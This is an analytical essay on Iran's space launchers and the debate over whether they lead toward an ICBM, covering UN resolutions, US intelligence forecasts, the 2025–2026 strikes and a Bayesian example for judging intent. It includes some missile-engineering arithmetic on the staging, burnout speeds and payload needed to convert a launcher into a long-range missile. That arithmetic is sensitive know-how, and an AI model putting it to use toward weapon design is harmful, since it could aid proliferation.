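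CSIS repeats a 2010 estimate that Simorgh could carry a one-tonne warhead 4,000 km, and that the payload would have to fall to about 100 kg to reach 5,500 km. The 100 kg figure can't be right if Simorgh can put 250 kg into orbit, because ending the last burn early would send the same 250 kg at least 5,500 km. Either the estimate is too low or Simorgh lifts less than its designers intended. Iran's early figure was a 60 kg satellite, which fits the range estimate better. But AP's *Iran says it conducted a successful space launch* (2024) reports Iran's statement in December 2024 that a Simorgh had carried the heaviest payload in the programme's history, so 250 kg may be the better figure.

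The Defense Intelligence Agency's remark about ICBM range is therefore probably true for a satellite-sized payload, but it isn't true for the nuclear warhead Iran is known to have designed, which would weigh several times as much with its heat shield.

Iran's engineers also learned little about re-entry from its satellite launches. A separate programme of animal flights brought capsules back, including one with a live monkey in December 2013. But a capsule that goes straight up to 120 km returns at about 1.5 km/s, and each kilogram has to shed less than a twentieth of the energy that a kilogram of an ICBM warhead does. Hildreth concluded from the animal flights and Iran's plans to send up astronauts that the space programme was "not simply a cover", because committing people and money to them made little sense if the programme existed to mask an ICBM. This is reasonable evidence that the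 space programme was real, although a real space programme could still help a missile programme.

Grego (2017), in *Simorgh Launch*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gave practical reasons for Iran to want satellites. Iran is a large country of deserts and mountains, with frequent earthquakes and hostile neighbours to watch. Heavier satellites in higher orbits would last longer and do more than those Safir had launched. However, she had seen no published data from any of the four satellites already launched, which fits a programme run largely for prestige.

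The launches were fairly open. Researchers using commercial satellite images followed preparations for the January 2019 flight almost from the start, and were watching the site about a week before Pompeo announced that a launch was coming. Iran's communications minister admitted that the launch had failed and posted a video of it. In 2017, however, Iran had claimed success for a launch that never reached orbit. When Iran wanted to keep a missile test secret, it did not present it as a satellite launch. Hildreth describes medium-range missile flights in 2010 and 2011, some into the Indian Ocean, that Iran acknowledged only after reports of them leaked.

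By 2020 the two sides disagreed less about engineering than their public statements suggested. The Foreign Policy Research Institute called Pompeo's phrase "neither entirely true, nor entirely false". Elleman told RFE/RL that there was "nothing untrue" in what Pompeo said, but that Iran learned too little from the launches to make a big difference. He had also accepted that each launch gave missile experts training and data. On the other side, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iran had begun its launchers as an extension of its missile programme but had "genuine civilian and military space launch goals". Its director, General Robert Ashley, had told Congress in March 2018 that Iran had no ICBM capability and that turning Simorgh into an ICBM was "many years out".

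Analysts still disagreed about priorities. Elleman wanted governments to concentrate on the Khorramshahr, a medium-range missile with more energetic propellants than the Shahab-3, because Iran could develop it into a smaller, more mobile ICBM. Lewis worried more about large solid-fuel motors, for which satellite pictures had shown test activity in 2018. Markus Schiller, the German engineer who had modelled the Unha, said he would look for a new main engine, since Simorgh's could not power a sensible ICBM.

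### "Capable" and "designed to be capable"

The same launches also caused a legal dispute, because the UN Security Council changed its rules for Iran between Safir's fourth successful flight and Simorgh's first. Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, had imposed a binding ban, saying that Iran "shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches that used ballistic missile technology. Omid was launched before the ban, but Safir's next three successful launches broke it.

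Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed the nuclear deal, replaced the ban with wording that "called upon" Iran to refrain from work on missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including any launch that used "such" technology. Most lawyers read "called upon" as a strong political appeal that creates no legal duty. The phrase "designed to be" also changed the test from what a missile could carry to what its makers intended it to carry.

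Western governments still applied something close to the old test. At a Security Council meeting in July 2016, the British representative said that the missiles Iran had tested were "inherently capable" of delivering nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations summary. On the day of the Simorgh launch in July 2017, a State Department spokeswoman called it a violation of resolution 2231, as Reuters' *U.S. says Iran rocket test breaches U.N. resolution* (2017) reported. Two days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany used a weaker word. Their joint text, the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran* (2017), called the launch "inconsistent" with the resolution, which was the strongest charge a non-binding request could support.

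The four governments then wrote to the UN that Simorgh, if configured as a missile, would have a range of over 300 km and enough payload for a nuclear warhead. AFP's *US, Europeans push UN action over Iran rocket launch* (2017) quotes the 300 km figure, which is the MTCR's range threshold for nuclear-capable missiles. Resolution 2231 concerns what a missile was designed to do, so meeting that threshold proves little by itself. By the MTCR's threshold, eight of Iran's 13 types of ballistic missile were nuclear-capable, including copies of Scuds that the Soviet Union had designed for export with conventional warheads.

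Iran replied that it had no nuclear weapons programme, so it could not have designed a missile to carry nuclear weapons, and that satellite launchers were a civilian matter. Russia supported Iran. In August 2017 the Russian ambassador sent the UN secretary-general his government's paper on how to carry out the resolution (Nebenzia 2017, *Letter dated 16 August 2017*). Russian diplomats argued that the resolution's call on Iran was not a prohibition, and that nobody had shown that Iran's missiles were designed for nuclear warheads.

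In *Are Iran's Ballistic Missiles Designed to be Nuclear Capable?*, Elleman and Fitzpatrick tried to apply the resolution's test to each missile by looking at its ancestry and whether its nose could hold a bomb. They judged that Iran had designed the Shahab-3 to deliver nuclear weapons, and Safir and Simorgh to launch satellites. Their method depended on good evidence, and new evidence soon changed their answer for other missiles. In April 2018 Netanyahu published captured Iranian drawings of a device 585 mm wide inside a Shahab-3 nose about 720 mm wide. The device would not fit the narrower nose of the later Ghadr, so Elleman and Fitzpatrick withdrew their finding that Iran had designed the Ghadr for a nuclear weapon.

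Their finding about the Shahab-3 also gave Western governments a better argument than the MTCR threshold. The resolution covered launches that used technology from missiles designed for nuclear weapons, and Simorgh used four engines from such a missile. Elleman still thought the launch broke neither the wording nor the spirit of the resolution. He could have answered that the design of the nose determines whether a missile is nuclear, since the same engines could also lift a conventional warhead. The text supports either reading, and no body ever had to choose between them because the resolution only made a request. That request expired in October 2023, and the UN restored the older resolutions, with their binding ban, in September 2025.

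### The ICBM expected by 2015

American officials had been predicting an Iranian ICBM since the 1999 National Intelligence Estimate. In April 2010, before any test had been seen, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that "with sufficient foreign assistance" Iran could by 2015 develop and test an ICBM able to reach the United States. In February 2012 Israel's finance minister, Yuval Steinitz, said that Iran would have such missiles in two to three years. The House of Representatives voted that year to spend $103 million on plans for a missile defence site on the East Coast, but the Senate's version of the bill left out the money.

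Others doubted the 2015 date at the time. Russian experts told American officials that Iran lacked the structural materials for long-range missiles and could build prototypes at most. Hildreth wrote in December 2012 that an ICBM by 2015 was increasingly uncertain because Iran was getting less foreign help than the forecast required, sanctions were making parts harder to buy, and Iran had not begun the kind of flight tests that an ICBM needs.

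Iran had not tested an ICBM by the end of 2015. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Overdue ICBM* (2015) described how later estimates dropped the 1999 analysts' judgments of likelihood, kept 2015 as a date by which Iran "could" test one, and added conditions that made the warning "almost meaningless". The article also reported that outside experts doubted Iran could field an ICBM before 2020, and Iran did not field one by then.

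Iran may have met part of the condition about foreign assistance through its engineers' work on the 80-ton booster, but it did not fly a rocket with such an engine. It may not have received the engine, or its leaders may have decided that the drawbacks of a missile with that range outweighed its benefits. These explanations could not be distinguished by a forecast of technical capability alone. The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review said that Iran's desire to counter the United States "could drive it to field an ICBM", but gave no date.

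Simorgh failed again in February 2020. Two months later, Iran put a satellite into orbit on the Qased. The Revolutionary Guards had built this launcher, which outsiders had not known existed.

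## 2020 to 2026: the Revolutionary Guards' launchers and the war with Iran

On 22 April 2020 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps launched Qased, a partly solid-fuelled rocket that put a small military satellite, Noor-1, into an orbit about 440 km up. The Guards are separate from the regular army, operate most of Iran's ballistic missiles, and would fire any Iranian ICBM. The earlier launchers, Safir and Simorgh, had flown for a civilian space agency, and their liquid fuel made them poor weapons.

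### What was new about Qased

Qased has three stages. The first uses a liquid-fuel engine of the Shahab-3 family, which was not new. The second is a solid-fuel motor with a light composite casing and a nozzle that swivels to steer the rocket, and the third is a smaller solid-fuel motor. The Guards launched Qased from a trailer that carries the rocket and raises it upright, but the system was only partly mobile because crews still had to fuel the first stage and used a prepared site. The second stage mattered more, since long-range solid-fuel missiles need light casings and swivelling nozzles.

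Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, said the launch of Noor-1 proved that Iran's claims of a peaceful programme "were lies", according to the US Institute of Peace's *Iran's Ambitious Space Program*. He was right that Iran no longer had a purely civilian programme. But the launch was not a very good example of a civilian programme serving as cover for missile development, because the Guards never called Noor-1 civilian. They hid the rocket until it flew, then announced its purpose. Their commander, Hossein Salami, said that powerful armies could not plan a complete defence without being in space.

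The Guards also seem to have wanted the satellite itself. USIP says Iran claimed to use Noor-1 in its first months for tasks such as tracking tankers that carried Iranian fuel to Venezuela and photographing al-Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The US military told CNN in June 2021 that the satellite was not working. Even a satellite that worked badly gave the Guards a military reason to build launchers, much as spy satellites did for North Korea.

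### Zuljanah and Qaem-100

On 1 February 2021 the defence ministry tested another launcher, Zuljanah, on a flight that was not meant to reach orbit. USIP describes it as similar to Simorgh, but the two have little in common besides their payload. The Guards first flew their Qaem-100 in November 2022. The figures below are Iran's claims, except for Simorgh's weight.

| | Simorgh | Zuljanah | Qaem-100 |
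| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Defence ministry and space agency | Defence ministry | Revolutionary Guards |
| Fuel | Liquid in the main stages | Solid in the two lower stages, liquid in the third | Solid in all three stages |
| Weight | 70 to 87 tonnes | 52 tonnes | Not announced |
| Payload to a 500 km orbit | 250 kg | 220 kg | 80 kg |
| Launcher | Fixed pad | Fixed pad or mobile launcher | Mobile launcher |

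Tal Inbar, an Israeli missile specialist, said in Ynetnews' *Missiles, intelligence and nukes* that Iran had no pressing technical need for an all-solid-fuel launcher. He concluded that the Guards had built Qaem-100 to advance long-range missiles under civilian cover.

His first point is mostly sound. Liquid engines usually get more speed from each kilogram of propellant, and Iran already had a liquid-fuel launcher that could lift three times as much. India and Japan began with solid fuel because it was easier for beginners, a reason that did not apply to Iran. But the Guards had been making solid-fuel missiles for years, so their engineers knew that technology best. An army that expects to lose satellites in a war might also want a rocket that can replace them at short notice.

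The second point goes further than the evidence. Choosing solid fuel where liquid would lift more, and a mobile launcher for a rocket that could use a fixed pad, suggests a hedge, but it does not show that the satellites were a pretence. Qaem-100 later put working satellites into orbit.

### Why a large solid motor is closer to an ICBM

Simorgh's crew has to fuel it at a fixed pad, where it is visible to satellites overhead. A solid motor leaves the factory with its propellant already inside, so a crew can drive a solid-fuel missile out of a tunnel, raise it and fire it.

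Solid propellant also makes the rocket smaller. It weighs about 1.75 tonnes per cubic metre, while nitric acid and kerosene in the proportions a Nodong engine burns average about 1.3, so the same weight of propellant takes up roughly a quarter less room. Zuljanah weighs around 60% as much as a fully loaded Simorgh for nearly the same claimed payload. At 52 tonnes it is in the same class as India's Agni-V, which travels on a truck, although a large launch trailer is hard to build.

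Zuljanah also has more thrust for its weight than Simorgh. Iran gave Zuljanah's first stage a thrust of about 75 tonnes, or 1.4 times the rocket's weight, while Simorgh's four engines produce about 1.2 times Simorgh's weight. Solid motors the size of Zuljanah's usually burn out in a minute or two, compared with around seven minutes for Simorgh's second stage, so they avoid most of that stage's gravity losses.

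Zuljanah would also be simpler to convert into a missile than Simorgh. Engineers could remove its weak liquid third stage and mount a warhead on the two strong solid stages. They would have to write new guidance software and check that the frame could bear the load. With Simorgh, they would have to replace the second stage, and the rocket would still be too big to hide.

None of this made the Guards' launchers ICBMs. Qaem-100 was the right kind of rocket but far too small. A missile can carry more than a launcher built from the same stages, but even twice Qaem-100's claimed 80 kg payload would be a fraction of the weight of an early nuclear warhead and its heat shield. Satellite launches also gave the Guards no practice at long-range re-entry.

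### Elleman changes his emphasis

Michael Elleman had argued for years that Simorgh was a satellite launcher and that protests against it were a waste of effort. He was much more worried about the Guards' programme in the report he wrote for IISS after the Qased flight. The National reported his estimate that a launcher rebuilt around the solid motors of the Sejil, an Iranian medium-range missile, could carry 1,000 kg for 2,500 km.

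He argued that no military had turned a liquid-fuel launcher into a missile, but that Israel and India had converted solid-fuel ones. He wrote that Iran could do the same in five to ten years if the Guards' programme continued "unabated". The Indian example is well supported, but the Israeli one depends on an unproven link between the Shavit launcher and the Jericho III missile.

His view had changed less than it may seem. In 2019 he had already said that Iran's rivals would be right to protest if large solid boosters appeared on its launchers. He judged both rockets by whether their parts would suit a weapon, and the Guards' rocket came closer to meeting that standard.

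The estimate is easy to misread. It concerned how long Iran might take to turn a launcher into some kind of missile, and a range of 2,500 km is well short of intercontinental. The minimum burnout speed is about 4.5 km/s for 2,500 km and 6.1 km/s for 5,500 km, so the missile would have to gain another 1.6 km/s. Suppose it weighs 25 tonnes, a little more than the Sejil. A new first stage underneath, with an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s and 12% of its weight in casing and nozzle, would have to weigh about 29 tonnes:

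2.5 × ln(54 / 28.5) ≈ 1.6 km/s

The result is a 54-tonne missile, before allowing for the extra gravity loss. It would need about another 1.1 km/s to reach most of the United States.

Because of that sum, Elleman wanted governments to negotiate a deal that would let Iran keep launching satellites but bar it from using solid motors larger than the Sejil's first stage. The whole Sejil weighs about 24 tonnes, so a 29-tonne motor would break the limit, but Iran could still put small satellites into orbit, as it had with Noor-1. This would have been better than a ban on all launches, because other governments could check a motor's size from photographs and Iran would have had something to gain by complying.

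A builder could get around the proposed limit on motor diameter by firing several smaller motors side by side, but that makes a wide, awkward rocket, which is a handicap in a mobile missile. No government negotiated such a deal, and Zuljanah's first stage was already over the proposed size when it flew in February 2021, at about 1.5 m across against the Sejil's 1.25 m.

### The launches of 2024 and the tests of 2025

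| Date | Rocket | Satellite | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 April 2020 | Qased | Noor-1 | In orbit |
| 1 February 2021 | Zuljanah | None | Suborbital test |
| 8 March 2022 | Qased | Noor-2 | In orbit |
| 26 June 2022 | Zuljanah | None | Suborbital test |
| 5 November 2022 | Qaem-100 | None | Suborbital test |
| 27 September 2023 | Qased | Noor-3 | In orbit |
| 20 January 2024 | Qaem-100 | Soraya | In orbit, at about 750 km |
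| 28 January 2024 | Simorgh | Mahda and two smaller satellites | In orbit |
| 14 September 2024 | Qaem-100 | Chamran-1 | In orbit, at about 550 km |
| 6 December 2024 | Simorgh | Fakhr-1 and a small space tug | In orbit |
| 21 July 2025 | Qased | None | Suborbital test |
| September 2025 | Not identified | Not known | Rocket trail over Semnan province |

The table leaves out failures, including a satellite launch in June 2021, but the improvement is still large. By USIP's count, more than two-thirds of the satellites Iran launched between 2008 and 2019 failed to reach orbit, compared with about 5% for other space programmes. In 2024 four launches succeeded, two of them by Simorgh, which had never reached orbit before. Qaem-100 carried Soraya and Chamran-1, the two satellites that Mehr News' *ABD istihbaratı İran’ı “yükselen uzay gücü” olarak tanımladı* (2026) singled out.

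A liquid-fuel rocket and a solid-fuel rocket with different owners both launched successfully in the same year, which is hard to explain as one missile project. Qaem-100's two successes are only weak evidence that it is reliable, since a rocket that works 70% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding twice in a row.

Iran put no satellite into orbit on its own rockets in 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June in what the Heritage Foundation (2026) describes as an operation to destroy Iran's ballistic missile inventory, and the United States struck nuclear sites nine days later. Iran tested its Qased launcher in July, less than a month after the fighting ended.

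The September flight is less clear. Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that open-source researchers noticed an unusual trail, shaped like that of a climbing rocket, over Semnan, the province that holds Iran's main spaceport. He takes it as a sign that Iran was rebuilding its missile forces. An Iranian member of parliament said on television that the country had tested an intercontinental missile, but offered no evidence. The trail shows that something flew but doesn't identify the rocket or what it carried, and nobody reported a long-range impact.

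### The return of UN sanctions

No Security Council resolution in force covered Iran's satellite launches in 2024, because resolution 2231's request for restraint had expired in October 2023. Ynetnews repeated the American charge that Iran's launches violated Security Council resolutions, but that charge was out of date for the 2024 launches.

The gap closed in September 2025, when resolution 1929's binding ban on any launch that uses ballistic missile technology came back into force. Under resolution 2231, any party to the nuclear deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The older resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so one veto could bring them back. Britain, France and Germany sent that notice on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later.

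Under the text, any Iranian satellite launch is therefore illegal again, whatever its purpose and whoever owns the rocket. Iran, Russia and China say the three European governments had no right to trigger the ban's return, so Iran does not accept that it is bound. Iran's two tests in 2025 did not break the restored ban because they took place before it came into force.

### Sixty missiles by 2035

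On 13 May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a one-page chart of missile threats to the United States. The agency said the chart was meant to show the threats that a sophisticated American missile defence system would face (SatNews, 2025). A week later President Trump announced that he was speeding up that system, which he called the Golden Dome.

| ICBMs | In 2025 | In 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
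| China | 400 | 700 |
| Russia | 350 | 400 |
| North Korea | 10 or fewer | 50 |
| Iran | None | 60 |

The Iranian number depends on a condition that the table leaves out. According to a sentence elsewhere on the page, Iran's space launchers gave it a basis for a "militarily-viable ICBM" by 2035 if its leaders decided to build one. The map marks this as a potential capability with a dashed line from Iran to the United States.

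Readers soon dropped the condition. The Washington Times (2026) wrote in January that Iran "could field" up to 60 ICBMs by 2035, and in the next paragraph that Iran "will field" them. Senator Helms had made much the same mistake in 1999, when he treated a list of what North Korea could do as an existing threat.

Marcin Piotrowski, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, also criticised the projection in *Trump's Golden Dome Missile Defence Idea Faces Numerous Challenges* (2025). He objected that the agency had published it without a National Intelligence Estimate, which all the intelligence agencies would have had to prepare, and thought this suggested a wish to avoid debate. He added that the propulsion, structures and payloads of Iran's recent launchers might be hard to adapt to an ICBM.

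His suspicion about motive is only a guess, but the chart did leave out information that the 1999 estimate included. The estimate judged separately what Iran could do and what it was likely to do, and recorded where analysts disagreed. The chart has one number and no probability. The engineering objection is strong for Simorgh but weaker for Zuljanah and Qaem-100, whose motors are the kind an ICBM would use, even if they are too small at present.

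The agency's figure is hard to believe. North Korea first flew an ICBM in 2017, and eight years later the agency counted ten or fewer in its arsenal. To have 60 within ten years, Iran would have to decide to build an ICBM, design it, test it and then produce more of them than the agency expects North Korea to have by then. The agency did not publish its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether it based the figure on estimates of Iran's factories or on an assumption about what Iran would want.

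The 2035 date is more credible than the number. American analysts had said in 1999 that Iran could test an ICBM within a few years, and in 2010 that it could do so by 2015. The new date was 20 years later, although Iran's rockets had improved a great deal. Part of the shift comes from a stricter standard, because a "militarily-viable" missile needs much more than one test flight. The rest looks like a correction of forecasts that had been too early.

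### The threat assessment and the president

In its 2024 annual joint threat assessment, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) warned that work on satellite launchers "would shorten the timeline" to an Iranian ICBM, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian Space Agency head announces ongoing development in satellites, data*. In the March 2026 edition, published during the war, ODNI (2026) wrote that before the American operation Iran had developed launchers it could use to build a "military-viable ICBM by 2035 should Tehran decide to do so".

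This repeated the agency's sentence of the year before almost word for word, but without the figure of 60 missiles beside it. The same page includes a forecast that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The total probably came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's chart, which adds up to about 16,500. Iran's 60 would make up less than 0.4% of that, and most of the rest are Chinese and Russian cruise missiles, so the case for a large missile defence hardly depended on Iran.

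Neither document supported Trump's warning, before the war began on 28 February 2026, that Iranian missiles would soon be able to reach the United States. Unnamed intelligence officials told reporters that he was exaggerating, and pointed to the 2035 estimate. Everhem's *Why the Intelligence Community is Wrong About Iran’s Missile Timeline* (2026), an unsigned commentary, argued that those officials were judging Iran by the standards of the 1990s.

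North Korea flew an ICBM within ten months of announcing the engine that probably powered it, and Iranian technicians had worked on an 80-ton booster there. If Iran had such an engine or could buy one, it might have been able to build an ICBM in less than the estimated ten years. But no Iranian rocket had flown with such an engine, and past forecasts about Iran give no reason to expect an ICBM ahead of schedule. "By 2035 if Iran decides" is also a different claim from "soon", because it depends on a decision that, on the evidence the agencies had published, Iran had not yet made.

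After the war started, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, kept to the cautious version in public. At the Senate hearing on the assessment, she named Iran among five countries developing missiles that could reach the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. She also said that Pakistan's long-range missile work "could include ICBMs". Pakistan was an American partner with nuclear weapons but no satellite launcher of its own, so analysts also worried about routes to an ICBM that didn't involve a satellite programme.

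### The strikes on space sites

In early March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, announced that they had struck "Iran's equivalent of Space Command". He said the strike "degrades their ability to threaten Americans". DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the briefing included no further details of the site. The Guards' space command belongs to the same aerospace force that operates their missiles, so Cooper's phrase could have referred to satellites, jamming or missile units.

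On 31 March Cooper claimed "space superiority" over Iran. Novelly (2026) reported in *The U.S. has declared 'space superiority' over Iran* that, according to the command, the earlier strike had harmed the Guards' ability to coordinate retaliation. That reason concerned the war then under way, not an ICBM in 2035. The experts Novelly consulted wondered what superiority meant against a country whose military space programme was just beginning and which relied heavily on other countries' satellites.

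Israel gave a reason closer to the old charge that satellite work was cover for missile development. Its forces struck an aerospace headquarters on 8 March, and The Jerusalem Post wrote that satellite technology there might contribute to a nuclear weapon able to hit the United States. The newspaper linked the site to Khayyam, an observation satellite that Iran acquired from Russia, and reported Israeli worries that it would help Iran launch ICBMs. That worry makes little sense, because a Russian Soyuz rocket launched Khayyam from Kazakhstan in 2022, and the launch taught Iranian rocket engineers nothing. The satellite could help Iran choose targets, which was a more immediate concern for Israel.

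Javan Online (2026), an Iranian news site, reported that the Iranian Space Research Centre, a civilian body, was one of the main targets of the war and was heavily damaged. The centre's acting head, Nader Makari, said that the loss of the building had not stopped the work. In 2019 the United States had imposed sanctions on the civilian space agency and two of its research institutes, because Pompeo considered the programme cover for missiles. By 2026, being separate from the Guards did not protect the agency's laboratories.

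Attacks on solid-fuel production probably set back the launchers more than attacks on offices did. A factory that mixes and casts propellant for missiles can do the same for a launcher, and Israel had been hitting such sites since October 2024. One of them, near Shahroud, is also where the Guards launch their satellites. Any damage there would have slowed both Qaem-100 and the missile force.

### What survived

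The Defense Intelligence Agency published a new edition of *Challenges to Security in Space* on 26 October 2026. Its information was current as of July, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). The agency still listed Iran as an emerging space power. According to Anews, the agency judged that Iran could challenge American military operations in the Middle East despite the strikes, and was still expanding its military and civilian space programmes.

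Press accounts of the Defense Intelligence Agency's report cited more evidence about satellites and jammers than about rockets. Iran had used ground-based equipment that can disrupt GPS signals, and was making its own guidance and navigation systems harder to jam. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counted about a dozen working Iranian satellites. The agency listed economic development, military modernisation and national prestige as the aims of the space programmes, according to EconoTimes' *DIA Reports U.S. and Iran Took Offensive Space Actions* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DIA Security Report Examines Adversary Nations’ Space Goals* (2026) noted that the report's 2019 edition had instead stressed that Iran's launches could be a way to test missile technology.

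A dozen satellites in orbit are no evidence of how many launchers, pads and motor factories were still usable. Russian rockets had launched some of the satellites, and a satellite keeps working after its launch site is gone.

In July 2026 Hassan Salarieh, the head of Iran's civilian space agency, told the Tasnim news agency that Simorgh and Qaem-100 had reached an "acceptable" level of maturity. The Jerusalem Post reported that he planned to begin testing more advanced launchers soon and to upgrade Simorgh to carry a larger payload. He did not describe Qaem-105 as ready, though the Guards had promised it for the spring of 2025 with twice Qaem-100's payload. He had an obvious motive to sound confident after a war, and announced Iranian launch dates have often been years too early.

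He also expected to open a new launch site at Chabahar, on the south-eastern coast, within months. A fixed pad there suits satellite launches because rockets can head south over open sea and drop their stages in the water. The site would be a bad place to keep a weapon, since an enemy navy could reach it easily. A launch from Chabahar would still break the restored UN ban, even if its payload were clearly a satellite.

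## What a launch can show about its purpose

If Iran launches a satellite from Chabahar, people will argue again about whether it wants an ICBM, and the launch will do little to settle the question. A government that wants only satellites has to launch rockets unless it pays another country to do it, but a government that wants missiles learns from launching the same rockets. An event helps observers tell the two aims apart only if it is much more likely under one than under the other.

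The overlap between satellite launchers and ballistic missiles is greatest early in a programme. As 38 North pointed out, a country has no reason to build a separate rocket for satellites until they are larger than its bombs.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

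odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe any real country. An observer starts by assigning a 40% probability, or odds of 2 to 3, to the claim that a government intends to turn its satellite launcher into an ICBM.

| Evidence | Chance with a missile aim | Chance without one | Ratio | Observer's new probability |
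| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful satellite launch | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 43% |
| Then a re-entry test | 30% | 1% | 30 | 96% |
| Or no re-entry test | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 35% |

The launch raises the odds of a missile programme only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.75. The re-entry test multiplies them by 30, because satellite programmes rarely need a warhead's heat shield. If the launch passes without such a test, the probability drops to 35%, a little below the initial 40%. Most missile builders in the example would not have tested on that flight anyway, so the absence of a test is only mildly reassuring.

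How much reassurance each further launch without a re-entry test gives depends on how missile builders behave. If a builder had a separate 30% chance of testing on each flight, five launches in a row without a test would lower the probability of a missile purpose to about 12%. But the 30% might instead mean that three missile builders in ten would ever test a warhead under a satellite label, while the rest would use openly military rockets. In that case, the fifth launch would add almost nothing to the first, and the probability would stay near 35%. North Korea behaved like the builders that use openly military rockets. It flew no known re-entry test on the Unha, and its ICBMs were different rockets.

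Three of the invented numbers matter a great deal:

- **The 90%.** Hayes notes that a launcher is only one route to an ICBM, since a state can also build missiles directly or modify ones it has bought. If a missile builder had only a 60% chance of launching satellites, a launch would lower the probability from 40% to 33%.
- **The 1%.** A country that brings film or animals back from orbit has an innocent reason to test heat shields. If the chance of a test without a missile aim were 10%, a test would raise the probability to 69%, not 96%.
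- **The starting 40%.** Someone who starts at 5% ends at 6% after the launch, and someone who starts at 80% ends at 82%. This is roughly what happened with Simorgh, when Pompeo and Elleman watched the same launches and neither had much reason to move.

The example also includes only two possible aims. Suppose the 60% probability of no missile aim splits into 35% that the government wants only satellites and 25% that it is hedging. A hedging government has not decided whether to build missiles, so it would launch and test just as one that wants only satellites would. The odds between these two possibilities would stay at 7 to 5 after any number of launches.

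### The signs observers used

Observers of real programmes relied on four kinds of evidence: the rocket's design, how it flew, who owned the programme, and what the government announced. The table's assessments of this evidence are based on later events, which observers could not have known about at the time.

| Kind of sign | Case | What observers saw | How it turned out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
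| Rocket design | Unha and Simorgh | Weak upper stages and a fixed pad | Good sign: neither rocket has become a missile |
| Rocket design | India's SLV-3 | Strong solid-fuel stages | Good sign: the first stage went into Agni |
| Rocket design | Japan's first launcher | Solid fuel | Misleading: no long-range missile followed |
| Rocket design | Unha-3 wreckage | Traces of nitric acid | Misleading: the engine needs it whatever the payload |
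| Rocket design | North Korea's 2016 engine | High thrust and storable propellant | Good sign: an ICBM flew within ten months |
| Flight behaviour | North Korea, 1998 | Path over Japan | Misleading: a launcher gains speed by flying east |
| Flight behaviour | Unha-3, December 2012 | Third stage turned sideways | Good sign that this flight was for a satellite |
| Flight behaviour | Discoverer | Heat-shielded capsules | Misleading as a warhead sign: they carried film |
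| Flight behaviour | North Korea, early 2022 | Low, short flights | Misleading: the rocket was a new ICBM |
| Ownership | India's SLV-3 | Civilian space agency | Misleading: the motor moved to a defence laboratory |
| Ownership | Simorgh | Built by a missile company | Little help: Iran had few other rocket builders |
| Ownership | Qased | Revolutionary Guards | Good sign of a military purpose, though the satellite had one too |
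| Announcement | Iraq's Al-Abid | A launcher and a missile, within days | Good sign |
| Announcement | North Korea's 2016 engine | Work for satellites | Misleading |
| Announcement | North Korea, early 2022 | Camera tests | Misleading: it left out the ICBM |

Rocket design was the most useful evidence of a launch's purpose, because a rocket performs worse when its design doesn't suit its purpose. However, design shows only what that particular rocket is suited for. Analysts were right that North Korea's Unha would make a poor weapon, but North Korea still wanted an ICBM.

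Governments also tend to present design evidence as though it revealed a plan. After the Qaem-100 flew in November 2022, Britain, France and Germany wrote to the UN Security Council about it. Binnie's *Europeans say Iranian satellite launcher could be intermediate-range ballistic missile* reports that their modelling showed the rocket would give Iran "a rapid route" to an intermediate-range ballistic missile if it carried a 500 kg warhead. This is a useful finding about solid-fuel motors, but the letter's phrase "if converted" leaves open whether Iran meant to convert the rocket.

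The way a rocket flies is good evidence of that flight's purpose but weak evidence of the programme's, because a state can launch a real satellite one day and test a missile the next. Outsiders also see only part of a flight, and in 2022 they needed unpublished measurements to identify a rocket.

Ownership misled observers in both directions, mostly because small countries have few rocket engineers. The same people would probably build both the satellite launcher and the missile, whether or not the space programme was a cover. Observers add to the error by counting one fact several times. Suppose a shared company, a shared engine and a shared test stand each seem to double the odds that a programme is meant to produce missiles. Treated as independent signs, they raise the probability from 40% to 84%. If all three follow from the country having a single rocket industry, they should count once,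 which raises it only to 57%.

Announcements are the weakest evidence, since they take almost no effort to make. Hildreth treated Iran's plans to send up astronauts as a sign that its space programme was real, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran rocket test* reported in 2017 that Iran had dropped those plans as too expensive. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Binnie's article reproduces an Iranian infographic that describes the Qaem-100 as able to carry a nuclear warhead, which contradicts the government's legal position. But a news agency's infographic is not policy, and the claim could be a bluff.

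### Jervis: can observers tell the weapons apart?

The general theory behind these judgements comes from arms control. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so even states that only want to be safe can frighten one another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence.

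If offensive and defensive weapons look different, peaceful states can recognise one another, get a warning when a state starts to buy offensive weapons, and agree to ban such weapons. If the two kinds look the same, a peaceful state buys what an aggressor would buy, and its neighbours learn little about its intentions from watching.

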